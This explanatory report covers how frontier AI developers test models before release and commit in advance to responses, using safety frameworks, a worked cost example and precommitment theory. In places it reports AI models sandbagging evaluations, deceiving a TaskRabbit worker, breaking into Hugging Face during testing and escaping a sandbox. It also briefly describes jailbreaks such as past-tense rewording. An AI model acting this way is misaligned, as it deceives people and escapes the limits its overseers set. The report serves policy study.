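# Knowing what an AI model can do before releasing it, and deciding the response in advance

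## What a release decision is and what developers know when they make it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether, when and to whom it will make a new model available outside the company. This report concerns the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A developer that releases a model's useful abilities also releases dangerous ones, because the same skill can serve both purposes. For example, a model that can find software flaws for someone to repair can also find flaws for someone to exploit.

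Since 2023, many leading developers have accepted, at least on paper, two principles for release decisions. They should find out what a model can do before they release it, and they should decide beforehand what they will do if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Both principles respond to the fact that the people who build a model do not know what it can do until they try it.

### Why abilities have to be found by testing

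In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions that the machine follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers instead train a general-purpose AI model. They set up a network of simple processing units and a procedure for adjusting the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are the model's weights. In the first phase, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and other material and have it make predictions, such as the next word in a passage. When a prediction is wrong, the procedure changes the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second phase, post-training, rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct proof or a working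 program.

Nobody programs the model to write malware or rescue a failed virus culture. If it learns such a skill, it does so because the skill helped it predict text or earn rewards.

Developers also cannot determine a model's skills by inspecting its finished weights. A model has billions or trillions of weights, what it has learned is spread across them, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Developers do know that more computing power tends to produce a better model, so they have good reason to expect the next one to be stronger, but they know much less about which tasks it will improve at and by how much. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training, and cannot give the kind of quantified assurance against harmful behaviour that other safety-critical industries often have to provide.

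A model's abilities can also change after training ends. The same weights can solve harder problems if the developer lets the model use more computing power on each answer, or adds software that gives it a memory, a web browser and tools for running code. So a test result describes a model in a particular set-up. To find out what a determined user could get the model to do, a tester has to reproduce the best set-up that user might build. Specialists call this elicitation.

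### From training to open weights

A model can pass through five stages, and the developer's power to undo its decision shrinks along the way.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team that builds and tests it | Everything: it can stop the run or delete the weights |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work such as writing code | Access, but not what the model has already done |
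| Limited access | Chosen testers or customers | Access, one user at a time if need be |
| General release through a hosted service | Anyone who signs up | Access for everyone at once, but not what users have already obtained |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing that others have already copied |

Companies deploy AI systems internally before any release. Outsiders see little of this use, although the systems that leading companies use themselves are more capable than those they offer the public. Internal deployment has begun to attract scrutiny. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the AI agents used inside their companies.

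In a hosted service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can add a filter overnight, close an account or switch the model off. A shutdown can come soon after release. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and in June 2026 it released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds.

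Switching a model off does not retrieve the answers it has already given. Some of those answers may still affect other models, because a rival can train a cheaper "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on running it or pass it on. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, without the developer having chosen to release them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they judged that the security of AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated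 attackers.

### Three questions in one decision

The question "Is this model safe to release?" combines questions about what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the surrounding protections hold. If a model knows enough to guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon, that knowledge is a capability. If the model declines when someone asks for help, that is a tendency, or propensity. Whether it still declines when someone tries to trick it depends on safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a capable model. These include training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, monitoring use, and guarding the weights against theft. One group of researchers got past a model's refusal training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

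Each question needs its own kind of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to try its best. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Testers measure propensity by observing what the model does under ordinary instructions. Propensity matters most for agents that act on their own, because they can cause harm without a malicious user. Testers usually check safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find ways past them.

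A model's tendencies can hide its capabilities from evaluators. Experimenters have seen models perform worse in evaluations than they do elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

How much weight a developer should give to a model's capabilities and to its safeguards depends on the type of release. Strong safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability if the developer hosts the model. They mostly can't if it publishes the weights, because users can remove them, so the decision then depends on capability alone. OpenAI took roughly this approach with its gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. It reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its "High" capability threshold.

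### A rule fixed in advance

A capability threshold, sometimes called a tripwire, is a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for a stated response. The threshold and its response together make an if-then commitment. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky defined this as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not.

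Bridge operators work similarly. An exposed bridge's rules may require high-sided lorries to wait once gusts pass 50 miles an hour. The operator chose that limit on a calm day and set it below the wind speed at which a lorry tips over. In a storm, the officer on duty reads the wind gauge and closes the lane to those lorries, without having to reassess the danger while impatient drivers queue at the barrier. The gauge corresponds to the capability evaluation, the 50-mile-an-hour limit to the threshold, and the lane closure to the response.

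The comparison is weakest on measurement. A gauge can give wind speed as a single number, but no instrument measures a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. In the ideal experiment described in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, researchers would give untrained people basic equipment and the model, then test whether they could make and release the weapon more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier stand-in tasks, and a cautious developer acts when the results suggest that the threshold is near.

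### How the practice developed

In February 2019, OpenAI made an early and much-discussed attempt at a cautious release. It had trained GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published only the smallest version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. OpenAI could not have reversed any of these releases, since each made weights public, but staging them gave it time to watch for misuse of the weaker versions before releasing the strongest. It had no published threshold for when to hold back or proceed, and made both decisions by judgement along the way.

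Written rules came four years later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents, generally called frontier safety frameworks, are published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Developers revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

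Also in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They are to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and define them so that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. If they cannot keep the risk below the threshold,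 they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise is strong, but the rest of the text gives signatories considerable discretion in applying it. They may define the risk thresholds through capabilities, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or estimates of the risk itself. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. A signatory may also change its approach later if it gives its reasons in public.

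These documents share an element already known as "if-then commitments". Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had used the term in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), where they called on AI companies to lay out such commitments. Karnofsky's primer, published in September 2024, took up the term and explained the idea at length for newcomers. Karnofsky discloses that he had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and had been encouraging companies to adopt it. When the primer appeared, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks in any detail.

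### How many developers have a framework now

By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had followed the original three. Four more organisations had by then joined the sixteen that signed at Seoul, so eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published no framework. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI.

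In a smaller count from July 2026, five of the nine leading developers graded by the Future of Life Institute had a public framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, though the three Chinese firms had signed domestic safety commitments. California's law SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment and to follow it, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law leaves the framework's standards to the company.

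Some frameworks also lack an if-then commitment. Of the twelve documents in METR's comparison, nine contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had both. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, four of those eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

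## Why capabilities should be known before release

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

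Testing a model before release avoids part of this dilemma. Nobody could have measured what cars would do to cities until cities were full of cars, but a model's ability to find flaws in software exists by the end of training, and its developer can measure it before anyone outside has access. Tests can't show how the world will respond, however. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a model might gain abilities from other models released later, or that society might prove less resilient than expected. The group of 21 included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and published four months before the first frontier safety framework. Much of the procedure they proposed reappears in those frameworks.

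### From permanent harm to early testing

Software companies routinely ship products with faults and fix them after customers complain. This works because most faults are small and visible, and fixing them puts things right. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous pathogen, no later update can undo the harm. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harms of that size, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts harmfully on its own. A developer following this rule doesn't wait for evidence that anyone intends to misuse the model.

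A developer that publishes a model's weights can't undo the release, and users can train away even the most reliable refusals. The developer therefore has to test the models users could make from it, as well as the one it plans to publish. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises testers to fine-tune the model (train it further), either to remove its safety filters or to add specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. It gives the same advice for hosted models that customers will be able to fine-tune.

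A developer that hosts its model has more options, but needs time to use them. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of protections before the models that needed them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before that model's launch by moving staff from various teams. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around the computers it uses to train and test models. This took substantial engineering work, had significant costs and delayed research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that discovers a dangerous ability after launch has to do this kind of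 work while the public is using the model.

Developers could schedule the work if they knew when each ability would arrive. Shevlane and colleagues recommended trying to predict this by testing earlier and smaller models and projecting the results forward. They also explained that these projections can fail, because some abilities appear only in larger models and performance on some tasks gets worse with size before it gets better. Even a finished model can have abilities that go unnoticed because nobody has thought to test for them in the right way. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when they prompted it to write out its reasoning step by step.

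Together, these premises imply that a developer has only a short period in which it can both know what its model can do and act fully on that knowledge. The period begins when there is a model to test and ends at release. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises. For example, if engineers could switch on adequate safeguards within an hour, a developer might reasonably wait for the first sign of trouble. If abilities arrived on a predictable schedule, a developer could predict much of what a test would show from the date alone.

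A test completed the night before a fixed launch leaves no time to respond to the results. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period, and advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about a model's release date.

### What a test is worth: an illustrative example

Testing takes money and time, and the results are sometimes wrong. Whether a test is worth running depends on how it changes the decision. The small calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

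A developer thinks its new model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability. Releasing the model as it is would be worth +20 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Adding full safeguards first would make the release worth +10 in either case, because the safeguards prevent the harm but cost money, delay the launch and block some legitimate users. Testing the model first subtracts 1 from the result. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The developer adds safeguards if the test flags the model and otherwise releases it as it is.

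| Choice | Value if harmless (95% chance) | Value if dangerous (5% chance) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | +20 | −1,000 | −31 |
| Add full safeguards without testing | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Test, and add safeguards only if flagged | +18 | −92 | +12.5 |

Each average weights the two outcomes by their probabilities. For plain release, that is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −31. Plain release is the worst choice even though the model is probably harmless, because the rare loss is so large. Without a test, the developer should put safeguards on everything.

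The 12.5 can be worked out from 1,000 such models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 45 dangerous models and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models and clears 855. The 140 flagged models get safeguards and bring in 10 each, the 855 cleared harmless models bring in 20 each, and the 5 missed dangerous models lose 1,000 each. The total is 13,500, or 13.5 per model. Subtracting 1 per model for the test leaves 12.5, which is 2.5 more than using safeguards on every model.

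A weaker test can leave the developer worse off than no test. If it catches only 80% of dangerous models, ten slip through and the average falls to 7.45, below the 10 available without testing. The developer loses by trusting the clean result. Safeguards are worth adding unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 1%. After a clean result from the 90% test, that chance is 5 in 860, or 0.6%. After a clean result from the 80% test, it is 10 in 865, or 1.2%, so the developer should still add safeguards.

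If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and the developer acts on the result, the average value is 50.5*s* − 32.95. A clean result should change the decision only if *s* is above about 83%, and the test is worth its cost only if *s* is above about 85%. Missing dangerous models matters more than raising false alarms, since increasing the catch rate by two percentage points would add 1.01 to the average value, while eliminating every false alarm would add 0.95.

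The case for testing is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, so without a test the safe choice is to withhold it, which yields nothing. If the developer publishes the models that pass the same 90% test and withholds the rest, the average is 11.1, so the test now improves on the safe choice by 11.1 instead of 2.5. This generously assumes that a dangerous model does no more damage with open weights than on a hosted service.

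Some developers put safeguards on models before tests show that the models need them. In December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a brief Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). This caution has drawbacks, which the example represents as the difference between 20 and 10. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in 2026 adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Anthropic deliberately set the filters on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, and expected users to find this frustrating.

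Two of the example's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Real safeguards sometimes fail, so a dangerous model with safeguards isn't as safe as a harmless one. Developers also don't know the true catch rate of their tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so that rate may be falling.

### Learning from use

OpenAI has long defended another way of learning about its models, called iterative deployment. It releases a series of models, watches what people do with them, and uses what it learns to improve the safeguards and the next model. *Safety at every step*, OpenAI's overview of its safety work, lists feedback from real-world use alongside training and testing. The objection to relying on tests before release is that millions of users will try things no team of testers would think of.

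The objection is partly right, and Shevlane and colleagues accepted much of it. They wrote that developers can't fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex setting, because users may find new uses or ways of prompting it, and the model may interact with other AI systems. They wanted developers to monitor released models, design new tests based on what they learn, and stay ready to withdraw a model at any time. They also expected developers to release a model gradually, giving more people access as evidence of its safety accumulated.

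The less damage a dangerous model does before someone notices and stops it, the more use can replace testing. Suppose that, in the example above, the developer can switch the model off quickly, so that releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100 instead of 1,000. Plain release is then worth 14, more than the 10 from putting safeguards on everything. The 90% test still helps, raising the value to 17. It stops being worthwhile only when the loss falls to about 33. The case for iterative deployment is therefore strongest for small, staged releases of a hosted model. It helps little with the first release of open weights, because what the developer learns can improve only the next model.

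Waiting for problems to appear after release works only if use reveals them. If a model gives bad legal advice, users will complain, and the developer can count the complaints. But someone using a model to plan a biological attack has good reason to hide it, and a few months without an attack are weak evidence that the model can't help with one. Monitoring users' requests on a hosted service can help detect such use, but only if the developer already knows which abilities to watch for.

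The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows what early use can reveal and what reversing a release involves. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with what it describes as the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

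Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

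According to Anthropic's later account, a report by Amazon researchers led to the shutdown. The researchers had used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed that this justified a shutdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company said nobody had shown it evidence of a broad bypass. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

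Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Much of this can be used to defend iterative deployment. Within days of the launch, people outside Anthropic had found a weakness and the government was acting on it. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could withdraw the model, train a fix and restore access in under three weeks. The weakness was in the safeguards, which are especially hard to test before release because attackers keep inventing new methods.

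But the reversal cut off every customer because of a technique that, if Anthropic is right, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. If Anthropic is wrong, or if the next bypass is more serious, switching the model off won't undo what users have already done with it. And if Anthropic had published the weights, it couldn't have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

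The case also shows why a developer that relies on user feedback should still measure capabilities first. Anthropic released the same model in two forms, with different safeguards for different users, because it knew how capable the model was at cyberattacks. It needed the same kind of knowledge to argue that the bypass was minor. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since proposed a way of scoring bypasses. One of its four criteria is how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. A developer can't apply that criterion without measuring what its model can do. Anthropic has an interest in the results of its own comparisons, however, and they would be more convincing if others had repeated them.

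### When release is too late

Testing a model only immediately before release misses the risks that arise earlier. By then, staff may have used it for months, testers may have run it on the tasks that worry them most, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of an if-then commitment that covers theft. Under it, a developer that can't protect the weights of a model with the dangerous capability in question shouldn't deploy or even store the model.

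Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests themselves might cause harm. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, evaluated GPT-4 before its release, it had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The harm was slight, but Shevlane and colleagues warned that in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers might end with the model doing so.

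In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the models did this while trying to complete a task. No customer was involved, and a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. California sued OpenAI later that year. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation for the court to decide.

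The incident reveals a circular problem with testing. A developer tests a model because it doesn't know how dangerous the model is, but it has to decide how securely to confine the model before it has the results. One answer is to start testing earlier. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing at regular intervals during training, so that each result helps developers anticipate what the next version may be able to do. Another is to confine every new model as though it were dangerous until tests show otherwise. This costs more for the same reason that putting safeguards on everything does in the example above.

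After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped research cluster work in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI now has a monitoring rule for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, which applies to every model at least as capable as one called Sol. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

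In late September, OpenAI proposed a checkpoint well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

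OpenAI gave its fullest reply on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the main protection is to confine models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Before and during internal deployment, the emphasis is on testing the model's behaviour and watching it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

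Internal deployment deserves its own review because it can give a model more access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's post, reports that once staff begin using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. A sandbox offers little protection when the model's job is to work outside it. Sandboxes also fail, as one did on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

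Anthropic also has a rule for models it uses internally, but it applies at a different time. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, covers the risk that such a model will act against its developer's intentions where the stakes are high, and the risk that it will automate research enough to speed up AI progress dangerously. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose much greater risks of either kind than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

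OpenAI reviews a model before staff get it and can decide to keep it from them. Anthropic's 30-day deadline applies to disclosures about a model already in use. Anthropic's policy does require a designated officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, and its periodic risk reports must cover how the company decided to deploy the riskier internal models. But the 30-day rule doesn't require the company to finish its analysis before deployment, and the count starts only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, however long the model has been in use. The rule does produce a public document that outsiders can examine. A developer could do both by reviewing the model internally before staff receive it and publishing the reasoning within a month.

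## Why the response should be fixed before the result is known

One objection to fixing the response in advance is that a developer knows more after testing a model than it did when it wrote its rule. It has the scores, the testers' notes and a clearer idea of what competitors are selling. That would seem to be the best time to decide what to do, and a rule from the year before could only get in the way. Economists once reasoned this way about central banks. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, recalls that people who wanted to bind policymakers used to cite the policymakers' ignorance or bad motives, which left no obvious reason to deny flexibility to one who was intelligent and well-meaning.

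Economists have since found such reasons, and they apply to AI developers too. Some concern the people who will decide on the release, and others concern what everyone else does while waiting for their decision.

### How a launch changes what people want

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers and economists call this self-binding, or precommitment. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional account, in which a person makes a decision while calm to prevent one made later under strong emotion.

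Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers someone who foresees that she will later want to do something she now wants herself not to do. He is interested in the hotel guest who asks for a room without a television because she expects to want to watch the late film. Most changes of preference don't involve this conflict, and a guest who expects to want the film usually books a room with a television.

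Release decisions can follow the same pattern. A year before launch, managers can easily agree to delay a model that could help someone make a weapon. In launch week, the same delay means disappointing customers and perhaps losing a lead to a rival. The weapon is as dangerous as before, but the managers now want something different, as they could have predicted.

Their earlier view may not have been the right one, though. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling found no neutral answer. He considers Captain Ahab of *Moby Dick*, who begs his sailors not to let the ship's blacksmith sear the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Schelling sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that this is easy for someone who isn't about to be burned. Someone writing a release rule is in a similar position, because the drawbacks of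 delay are still remote.

A better reason to side with the earlier view is that the decision affects other people. Schelling would help keep a violent drinker sober for the sake of the man's wife and children, even if the drunk self were the authentic one. If a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on outsiders, while much of the pressure to release it comes from the developer's hopes of gain.

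A company also differs from Ulysses because it is made up of many people. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that political actors try to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view that they are essentially acts of self-binding. A release rule fits Seip's description fairly well, because the directors and safety staff who write it this year are constraining next year's product managers, who may never have agreed to it and may have the power to get it changed.

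### Good plans that people have reason to abandon

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason for binding rules that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences changing. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people knew the government would never build these, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will, so they build on the plain and the government protects them. The government has made the best choice available at the time, yet everyone is worse off than if it had credibly refused in advance.

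Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker considers the whole future in each decision, so the problem isn't short-sightedness. In their two-period model, a planner who waits until the second period to choose a policy leaves out the product of two quantities, which are how much the expected policy changes what people do in the first period and how much that change is worth. By the second period, the planner can no longer influence the first and so has no reason to count this product. Waiting is harmless only if one of the two quantities is zero.

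If staff at an AI company expect a model to be released on schedule whatever the tests show, the sales team is likely to sign up customers and managers are likely to put engineers on features instead of safeguards. When a test then reveals a dangerous ability, the safeguards are unfinished and customers are waiting. Releasing the model with weak protection may look like the least bad option, even to a conscientious manager. If staff had believed from the start that a dangerous result would delay the release, they would have built the safeguards earlier and might have avoided the delay.

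Fixing the response in advance works only if people believe the rule will be followed. Barro concludes that a policymaker needs some mechanism that prevents the tempting choice later, even if everyone would favour it by then.

### Generous readings of the evidence

People who want a model to pass its tests can also misread the results without meaning to break a rule. They accept a low score, which lets the model pass, but look for faults in the test when the score is high. They may suggest that the answers had leaked into the training data, or that the task was easier than the real thing. Each doubt may be fair, but raising such doubts only about unwelcome results creates a bias.

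Scientists have a similar problem when they can choose, after seeing the data, which outcome to report or when to stop collecting. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Findings of no effect were more common among the 25 published later. Public registration of trials spread in those years, but medicine changed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much registration contributed.

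Results from psychology are mixed. *Preregistration in practice* tested the hypothesis that preregistered studies have fewer positive results than similar studies that weren't preregistered. It found no such difference, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. In a registered report, which is a stricter version, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect their data. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings, and reviewers rated their methods as considerably more rigorous. One plausible explanation is that a plan restrains researchers more when someone else has reviewed it first. If so, a developer's private rule for interpreting its own test results may achieve little.

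Cancer researchers use a simple rule set in advance, the "3 + 3" design, to find the highest dose of a new drug that patients can tolerate. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces the design to a course held in Brussels in 1972. Doctors give three patients the starting dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. They then count how many have a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect too serious to justify a higher dose.

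- If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one has, three more patients get the same dose. The doctors go higher only if none of the new patients has such a reaction.
- If two or more patients have one, whether among the first three or all six, the trial stops. The doctors take the dose below as the highest tolerable one.

The rule is crude, and with so few patients, doctors will sometimes raise a dose that is already too high. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* gives the rule's target as a dose that causes such reactions in about 20% of patients. If the true share of patients who react is *p*, the chance of moving to a higher dose is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵. That is 71% when *p* is 20%, and still 17% when *p* is 50%. But the rule prevents a researcher who has spent years on the drug from dismissing a single bad reaction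 as a coincidence. It also commits doctors in advance to collecting more data if the result is unclear.

Larger trials often combine fixed limits with the judgement of an independent monitoring board. The Women's Health Initiative gave hormones or a placebo to 16,608 women in one of its trials. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, its protocol named heart disease as the main measure of benefit and breast cancer as the main measure of harm. In 2000 and 2001, the board recommended telling participants that the hormones were no longer likely to protect the heart, but the trial continued because the overall balance of benefit and harm was uncertain. The researchers stopped it in July 2002, five years early. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that breast cancer risk had passed the limit set in advance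 and that a broader index showed more harm than benefit.

### What other people can do with a rule

With a stated rule, engineers know what to build. If a company expects its models to reach a threshold in two years, and its rule requires filters that resist determined attackers by then, managers can work backwards to decide whom to hire and when. Karnofsky, in a Carnegie Endowment primer, calls this a roadmap for safeguards. The rule also gives test designers a specific target, which is to find out whether a model is close to a particular ability. With only a general resolve to be careful, neither the engineers nor the test designers would know when their work was finished.

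Karnofsky also argues that people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about the future. Suppose one director thinks that within a year a model will be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, and another thinks this will never happen. They will probably disagree about whether to pay for strong safeguards today, but both can accept a promise to install them if a model gains that ability. The first expects the promise to bring protection soon, and the second expects it to cost little beyond the tests.

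The compromise is possible only while the outcome is uncertain, because once a test has shown the ability, the second director knows that keeping the promise will be expensive. Some disagreements remain even before the test. Karnofsky acknowledges that people who think the danger is huge and imminent may not find any test cautious enough, and that others doubt anyone can usefully weigh the pros and cons of an innovation in advance.

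Fixing the response in advance lets outsiders compare what a developer does with what it said it would do. If a developer promises only to do whatever seems best at the time, nobody can catch it breaking its word. Barro warns that every exception makes a rule harder to check, because a policymaker can blame a broken promise on an emergency. He would therefore keep rules simple and limit exceptions to well-defined events, such as major wars.

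### Forecasts, intentions, policies and commitments

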